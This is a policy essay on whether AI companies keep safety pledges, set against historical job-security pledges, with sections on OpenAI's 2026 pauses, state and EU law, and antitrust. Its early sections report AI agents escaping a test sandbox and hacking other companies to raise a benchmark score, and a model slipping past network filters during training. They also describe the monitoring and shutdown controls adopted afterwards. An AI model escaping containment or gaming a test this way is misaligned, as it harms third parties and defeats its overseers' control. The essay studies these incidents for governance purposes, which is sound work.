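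This pledge is best counted as abandoned, because OpenAI did not replace it with a new one. OpenAI could reply that three of the four years remained and that its alignment research continued, but without published figures, outsiders cannot check whether other teams later used the promised amount. The public learned about this failure from insiders, whereas Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment publicly and gave its reasons.

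### Two pauses in 2026

The first of OpenAI's pauses came after its own agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, 2026, and Axios reported that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could safely resume. On August 7, it determined that Astra might have a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks.

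OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes a slowdown at the company to these two developments. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI announced the pause after it ended, so most or all of it may have fallen in July and early August. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra projects were waiting to move to more secure systems.

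Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

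The second pause began on September 20. OpenAI had given a model a search task in training and restricted it to a stored copy of the web. The model found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. It later extended the pause to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own defenses to look for others.

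OpenAI says this pause lasted 11 days, from September 20 to October 1, but the full halt was probably shorter. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company decided on the full halt hours after disclosing other incidents on September 25, so it would have lasted about six days.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the system the company developed in response to these incidents. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their test environments. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before its release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company has held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when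 it needed more time to meet its standards. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the output also stops if that system fails. The company has also begun letting outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its safeguards on site.

### Did a pledge require the pauses?

The first pause was partly required. The Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards during development once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level. Its list of thresholds also calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for that level. So from August 7, OpenAI would have broken its own rules by continuing Astra as before. It continued some Astra training under its strictest security controls and presented the slowdown as its own choice. This is modest evidence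 that a framework can restrain a company, or at least that the company did roughly what its framework required.

The September pause is harder to trace to a pledge. By then OpenAI had formally rated Astra as Critical, so it needed adequate safeguards during development, and it had just discovered that one of them did not work. But when a safeguard fails, the framework explicitly requires only that OpenAI check the evidence and review whether its protections are sufficient. OpenAI could have done this while training continued, so it went beyond the framework's wording when it stopped its most capable models for most of a week.

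OpenAI's two pauses suggest that competition doesn't always override safety commitments. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it had no assurance that Anthropic or Google would wait. But both pauses were short and dealt with security problems that OpenAI knew how to work on. Neither shows whether it would stop for a year with no solution in sight.

OpenAI also had reasons to pause besides keeping its word. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, which exposed it to lawsuits and demands for regulation. This raised the penalty p in the formula for a self-enforcing promise, so continuing unchanged would have been risky even for a company that had made no promise.

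On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the whole industry limit how capable AI can become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

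AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, had earlier recommended a more precise promise for actions that are costly and ineffective when one company takes them alone. The company would commit to act if it received assurance that all the other leading developers would too, and would explain how they could give that assurance. OpenAI's proposal includes the conditional commitment but doesn't explain how other developers could give the assurance. The recommended promise and the clause in OpenAI's framework both depend on what competitors do, but the promise makes a company more careful when its rivals are careful, while the clause lets OpenAI be less careful when they are not.

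### The White House commitments

Companies have also made safety promises together. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders;
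2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. do research on risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

In most of these commitments, the companies promised to do something useful rather than to forgo a profit. They agreed to test models before releasing them but named no test result that would prevent a release. The original text also applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, so a company behind the leaders could sign without having a model that the text covered. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

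In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents. Leaks and press reports did not count, so each company's score depended on what it chose to disclose.

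The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but kept its methods secret would score zero, and it might have a good security reason for the secrecy. Some of the 11 companies also build few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them. The study can't establish how much the promises changed what companies did, since some were already testing their models and publishing reports. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did within six months of making a commitment, which would make this easier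 to judge.

The scores are therefore weak evidence about competition. OpenAI ranked first in a study that ended seven months after the company dissolved its Superalignment team. The White House commitment to "advance AI safety research" set no amount, so OpenAI could satisfy it with far less than 20 percent of its computing power.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies promised more in May 2024, at an AI safety summit in Seoul. Sixteen signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

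This was close to a shared pause commitment, but each company set its own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them. The text also included no penalty for breaking the commitment.

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the Paris deadline, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August. OpenAI (2025) reported its progress just before the Paris summit and described its Preparedness Framework as a "living document".

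METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' published safety policies and lists conditions for halting development among their shared elements. The Seoul commitments probably helped spread these conditions to companies that might not have adopted them on their own. But comparing policies can show only that a company promised to halt, and most companies have never publicly said they reached the point where they would have to.

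### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote clauses about rivals, but Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 depended more openly on what rivals did. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. OpenAI has to confirm that a particular rival has been careless before relaxing its own requirements, whereas Google DeepMind set itself no such test.

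Meta's February 2025 framework sets a safety threshold that depends partly on what its rivals have released. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, if it could not reduce the risk. But if another company had already released a model that was just as useful to attackers, Meta could conclude that its own model was not unique and that the threshold didn't apply. Meta could then continue development without using an escape clause, so it would have no exception to announce.

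The main limits in xAI's framework of August 2025 were fixed numbers. The company's models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits do not change when a rival releases something dangerous, but a fixed limit can still be lenient. A model that lied 45 percent of the time on MASK would have passed. The company could also rewrite either limit at any time.

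Anthropic's retreat was typical in one respect, because by 2025 four of the five companies had made their safeguards depend on what others did, either through an explicit clause or through a definition.

### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Companies had previously only promised to do several of these things. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

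A company may still lawfully weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of making an important change. The rule in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* is similar, except that it entitles employees to reasonable notice before the change.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach and goes into effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

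The European Union's AI Act is stricter because part of it doesn't depend on what a company has promised. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, though they help to define what counts as acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

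| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company have a safety framework and follow it? | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and publish it | Yes, if it signs the code |
| Must it report serious incidents? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it stop training if its safeguards are inadequate? | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it | No explicit rule, but it must reduce systemic risks |
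| May it weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but the duty to reduce risks remains |

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of its legally binding document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with the California and EU rules. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, and the pause commitment it dropped two months later was part of a policy it described as voluntary.

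Leaving some promises legally non-binding is sensible, because companies would otherwise have a reason to promise as little as possible. But the promises most likely to become expensive, such as stopping development at the Critical level, may then be the easiest to drop.

Older laws may apply to some of those promises. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told the state it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety, and Johnson's *California sues OpenAI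 over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses it of stonewalling state investigations.

The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. If it accepts the claim about deception, a company could face penalties for misleading the public about its safeguards even if it was free to weaken them. That would make it riskier to quietly ignore a published promise, but would not stop a company from openly withdrawing it.

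## How far the employment cases apply to AI companies

A company that openly withdraws a promise seldom faces legal consequences, whether the promise concerned jobs or AI models. A comparison of twenty pledges helps to identify what else can make a company keep its promises. The years run from the start of each pledge to the outcome in the last column.

| Pledge | Form | Who could enforce it | Rivals bound? | Source of money | Way out | Shock | Years | Outcome |
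|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, retirement pay (1966) | Contract | Union, arbitrator | Yes | Fixed fund | Payments could shrink | Containers | Ran its 5 | Kept, narrowly |
| West Coast docks, pay guarantee (1972) | Contract | Union, arbitrator | Yes | Capped fund | Payments can shrink | Containers, 1975 slump | Still in force | Kept |
| Kaiser Permanente (1999) | Contract | Unions | No | Current revenue | "Extraordinary circumstances" | None severe | Still in force | Kept |
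| New York docks, yearly income (1965) | Contract | Union | Partly | Levy on cargo | Men who refused work lost pay | Containers | Gradual, by 2004 | Narrowed |
| Large Japanese employers (about 1960) | Custom and law | Courts, unions | Within Japan | Smaller bonuses, pay restraint | Four legal tests | Long stagnation | About 30 | Narrowed |
| Lincoln Electric (1958) | Policy | Nobody, after notice | No | Flexible pay | Six months' notice | 1982 slump | 24 | Narrowed |
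| OpenAI, safety framework (2023) | Policy | Nobody until 2026 | No | Current funds | Company may rewrite it | Close rivals | 1.3 | Narrowed |
| Pacific Bell (1986) | Policy | Nobody, after notice | No | Current revenue | Vague clause | New competition | 6 | Replaced |
| West Coast docks, income guarantee (1960) | Contract | Union, arbitrator | Yes | Fixed fund | Excluded trade slumps | None | 6 | Replaced |
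| British docks (1947) | Law | Courts, joint boards | Partly | Levy on wages | None for employers | Containers | 42 | Replaced |
| Volkswagen (1994) | Contract | Union, supervisory board | No | Shorter hours, lower pay | Notice | Chinese rivals | 30 | Replaced |
| Anthropic, pause commitment (2023) | Policy | Nobody | No | Current funds | Careless rivals, from 2024 | Close rivals | 2.4 | Replaced |
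| General Motors (1984) | Contract | Union | Ford and Chrysler only | Budget in each contract | Excluded sales slumps | Lost customers, 2008 crisis | 25 | Abandoned |
| Kaiser Steel (1963) | Contract | Union | No | Share of savings | Covered automation only | Imports | 20 | Abandoned |
| IBM (to 1993) | Practice | Nobody | No | Mainframe profits | "Function of our prosperity" | Smaller computers | About 50 | Abandoned |
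| Digital Equipment (to 1991) | Practice | Nobody | No | Current profits | Nothing in writing | Cheap chips | Over 30 | Abandoned |
| Southwest Airlines (1971) | Practice | Nobody | No | Current profits | Nothing in writing | Activist investor | 53 | Abandoned |
| West Coast docks, container packing (1972) | Contract | Union | Not inland firms | Tax on containers | None | Court rulings | 0.3 | Abandoned |
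| New York docks, container packing (1969) | Contract | Union | Not inland firms | None needed | None | Regulator's order | 19 | Abandoned |
| OpenAI, computing power for safety (2023) | Announcement | Nobody | No | Share of its chips | None | Other uses for chips | 0.8 | Abandoned |

### What goes with survival

Pledges hold up better when someone outside the company can enforce them. In eight of these cases, nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge for long, and the company eventually loosened or dropped it in all eight. A union or court could enforce the other twelve. Three of those survived intact, and only four ended without a replacement. Of those four, courts or a regulator stopped two, Kaiser Steel's guarantee ended when its mill closed, and the US government made GM end its Jobs Bank. The main exception is Lincoln Electric, whose policy has lasted 68 years with one small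 cut. The pledges at IBM and Southwest also outlasted most of the contracts.

The two pledges that survived a severe shock intact both covered every major port on the West Coast. But the 1960 guarantee covered the same ports and ended at the first renewal. Lincoln and Volkswagen kept their pledges for decades even though their rivals had made none.

Pledges backed by money set aside in advance also tended to survive. IBM and Digital paid for job security out of profits, so they lost the money when they needed it. The West Coast fund and New York's levy kept paying as containers spread. GM is an exception because it set money aside for the Jobs Bank in one contract and ended the program in the next.

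Employers usually kept their pledges through a slump they expected to end, as Lincoln did in 2009 and Southwest after 2001. Permanent losses ended the pledges at IBM, Digital, Kaiser Steel and GM. Pledges on the docks survived even though containers permanently reduced the need for labor. Cargo was growing, and many of the men were close to retirement.

Companies rarely used their escape clauses. Pacific Bell chose not to argue that the condition in its clause had been met, and Anthropic never claimed that a rival had triggered its clause. Both rewrote their pledges instead. The wording of a pledge's exceptions therefore seems to matter less than how easily the company can change the pledge.

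The AI pledges have most of the features associated with failure in the employment cases. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) called Anthropic's commitments "public but non-binding", a description that also fit OpenAI's before California's law took effect. Rivals did not have to match these commitments, and the competition shows no sign of being temporary. AI companies are growing quickly, as dock traffic was. Growth makes a job-security pledge easier to keep because it gives the employer other work for displaced people, but it makes a pause more expensive for an AI company.

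### Who could take the workers' place?

Workers can strike, sue or quit when an employer breaks a pledge. An AI company's safety pledge mostly protects people who have no dealings with the company, so somebody else has to enforce it for them.

The company's own staff are the closest substitute. Staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for government help and did not threaten to stop work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes something more like a strike, in which each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough people at every leading company promised the same. A website would keep the names secret until enough people had promised.

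That condition would be hard to meet. If each of the seven companies on the proposal's list had an independent 70 percent chance of reaching the required number, the chance that all seven would reach it would be about 8 percent. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

Their bargaining power may not last either. Dockworkers could close the ports in 1971 because shipping still depended on their labor. AI researchers become easier to replace as AI does more of their work, and Anthropic's most important threshold is the point at which its models could replace them all. Staff would therefore have the least power to enforce a pause at that threshold.

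For now they have more influence through recruitment. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to cite such a practice, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

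Amodei says that customers sometimes have a similar effect. But customers also want better products soon. In September 2026, four subscribers sued the leading AI companies, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable.

If courts make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, insurers could demand safeguards before covering them. This would work best for ordinary losses. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, but victims of a catastrophe still could not collect more than the company and its insurers had. Neither would therefore have to account for the full cost in advance. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it is insufficient without regulation.

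Regulators could do the most, but much of what they would need has only been proposed. In November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. At the federal level, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

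Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to use embedded evaluators too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The comparison with banks overstates what the evaluators can do, because bank supervisors have legal powers. Evaluators whom a company invites in can report a broken promise but can't force the company to keep it.

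### Seeing a broken promise

Workers know when they have lost their jobs, but even people with inside access can be unsure whether an AI company has crossed a capability threshold, as METR's staff found at Anthropic.

This reduces the loss of reputation a company can expect from breaking a pledge. In the earlier example of a self-enforcing promise, a company stood to lose trust worth 90. If outsiders have only a one-in-three chance of recognizing the breach, the expected loss is 30, so a much smaller gain is enough to tempt the company to break its pledge.

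Some job pledges had the same weakness. IBM pressed people to leave for almost two years before it admitted that its full-employment policy was over, and Kaiser Permanente's unions cannot easily check whether managers consult them about every AI tool. But IBM's employees could at least describe the pressure they were under, whereas the people whom a safety pledge protects would usually not know that a company had reached a threshold.

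### Antitrust limits on a joint pledge

West Coast dock employers could bargain jointly with a union because US antitrust law largely exempts such bargaining. AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down have no such exemption.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a joint pause could violate US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds without considering the justification, such as agreements to limit output. A joint pause could be treated this way because it is, in form, an agreement by competitors not to develop or release products.

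Felstead applies this to a scheme designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. There is also little reason to expect the others to pause.
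- If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court might condemn it outright. The terms that would make it effective, such as duties to notify and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove that it existed.
- If each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still limit another's output.

A court might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages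 and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

The subscribers' lawsuit is an example of that risk. On September 12, Amodei published his proposal to slow AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. The subscribers sued six days later. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accept any company's right to slow down on its own and object only to companies agreeing to do it together.

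As Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs' complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, but even an unsuccessful lawsuit can make companies more cautious. AI companies may face antitrust penalties for making a promise together, whereas contract penalties apply when a company breaks its promise.

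The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a hostile response. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The suspicion is reasonable because a leader can benefit if everyone else has to hold back, and Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

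In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts mostly opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The Justice Department could, for instance, review a particular plan in advance. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because developers that stop when the law requires it are not conspiring. He does not expect Congress to pass one soon, however.

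Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could become the closest equivalent to the dock employers' association. The companies would probably face less legal risk in agreeing on how to test models than in agreeing on when to stop building them.

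### Does safety pay for itself?

Employers often recovered part of the cost of job security, because workers stayed longer and shared ideas that might otherwise have eliminated their jobs. AI companies can also recover part of the cost of some safety work. Customers do not want an AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems, so controlling agents better makes them easier to sell.

In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggested that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, which they expect not to crash. But an airline's customers are themselves at risk in a crash, while many of the people a dangerous AI model might harm would never have bought it.

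Suppose a delay costs an AI company 100 and prevents 1,000 in expected harm, of which the company would bear only 50. Society benefits far more than the delay costs, but the company loses 50. If liability made the company bear another 60 of the harm, it would gain 10 by waiting. A job pledge needs less outside incentive because the company keeps more of the benefit.

Competition is therefore more likely to wear away a promise to stop for as long as necessary than safeguards that make a product work better. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

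### Objections to the comparison

Twenty pledges are too few for statistics, and they aren't independent, since seven come from the docks and three from two AI companies. Writers also tend to remember the employers whose promises lasted, which makes job pledges look more durable than they were. This bias strengthens the warning about promises that no outsider can enforce, but it weakens any advice on making a pledge last, because we don't know how many forgotten employers set money aside and failed anyway. The comparison between Japanese and American employers in the Great Depression is more reliable, because it includes the many promises that employers broke.

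The stakes are also higher for AI companies, because a broken safety pledge may lead to deaths rather than lost incomes. That could make a company's leaders more determined to keep the pledge, since they would be in danger too. But it also gives them a justification for breaking it that employers lacked. If they expect a careless rival to build the same model, they can persuade themselves that staying ahead will save lives. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its pause commitment.

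Actual incidents seem to have influenced companies more than predicted ones. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026, both times after its models had got past their restrictions. Another explanation, from Amodei, is that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from extra time.

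Others may object that AI pledges were never meant to last. Karnofsky valued them as prototypes for regulation, and Amodei describes Anthropic's latest voluntary measures as first steps toward a framework he wants Congress to adopt. The framework would include audits, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

Voluntary practice can become law, as it did in Japan, where judges turned large companies' job-security custom into a rule for every employer. But a weaker custom would probably have produced a weaker rule. California and New York have likewise required AI companies to publish and follow their safety frameworks, but not to stop development. A pledge meant to lead to a law also has to last until the law passes, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development when no American law yet required a pause.

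### Designing a pledge that lasts

**Covering rivals.** Britain's dock scheme lost cargo to Felixstowe, a port outside the scheme, and dockworkers on both American coasts lost container work to inland depots. For AI, the strongest way to cover rivals would be a law requiring every large developer to stop at a defined threshold. Until such a law exists, a company could promise to match any pause that outside evaluators had verified at its main rivals. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause on such terms. A company making this promise would need legal advice on the wording, because the subscribers treat public offers and replies as an agreement in their lawsuit.

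**AI companies should set safety resources aside in advance.** The West Coast fund and New York's levy supported their guarantees for decades, while OpenAI's safety team reportedly had to keep asking for chips. An AI company could transfer a share of its computing power to its safety researchers every quarter and give an outside trustee the right to block the company from taking it back. The share should apply to current computing power so that it grows with the business, unlike the dockworkers' first fund and OpenAI's 2023 promise.

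AI companies could state in advance how a safety commitment can end, and give notice before ending or weakening it. Volkswagen's workers won a new guarantee in the months before the old one was due to end, and Pacific Bell's managers had about six months to prepare. Anthropic can publish a weaker policy on the day it takes effect. It could instead promise six months' notice and keep applying the old rules to any model already in training.

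**An outsider could settle disputes.** On the West Coast docks an arbitrator could decide what a promise meant, and in Japan a court can decide whether a company really needs to dismiss people. An AI company could let its embedded evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or whether a rival is careless enough to trigger an escape clause. The evaluators would need the right to publish their decision without the company's approval. If they could not reach a decision, the stricter safeguards would apply.

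**Safety commitments should allow partial compliance.** Lincoln and Volkswagen both cut hours to avoid having to choose between full employment and layoffs. An AI company could slow down in stages. It might freeze the computing power it uses to train new models at the first warning sign, halve it at the second, and stop training only if a danger is confirmed. Each stage would need its own published trigger, or the company could stay at the least restrictive one indefinitely.
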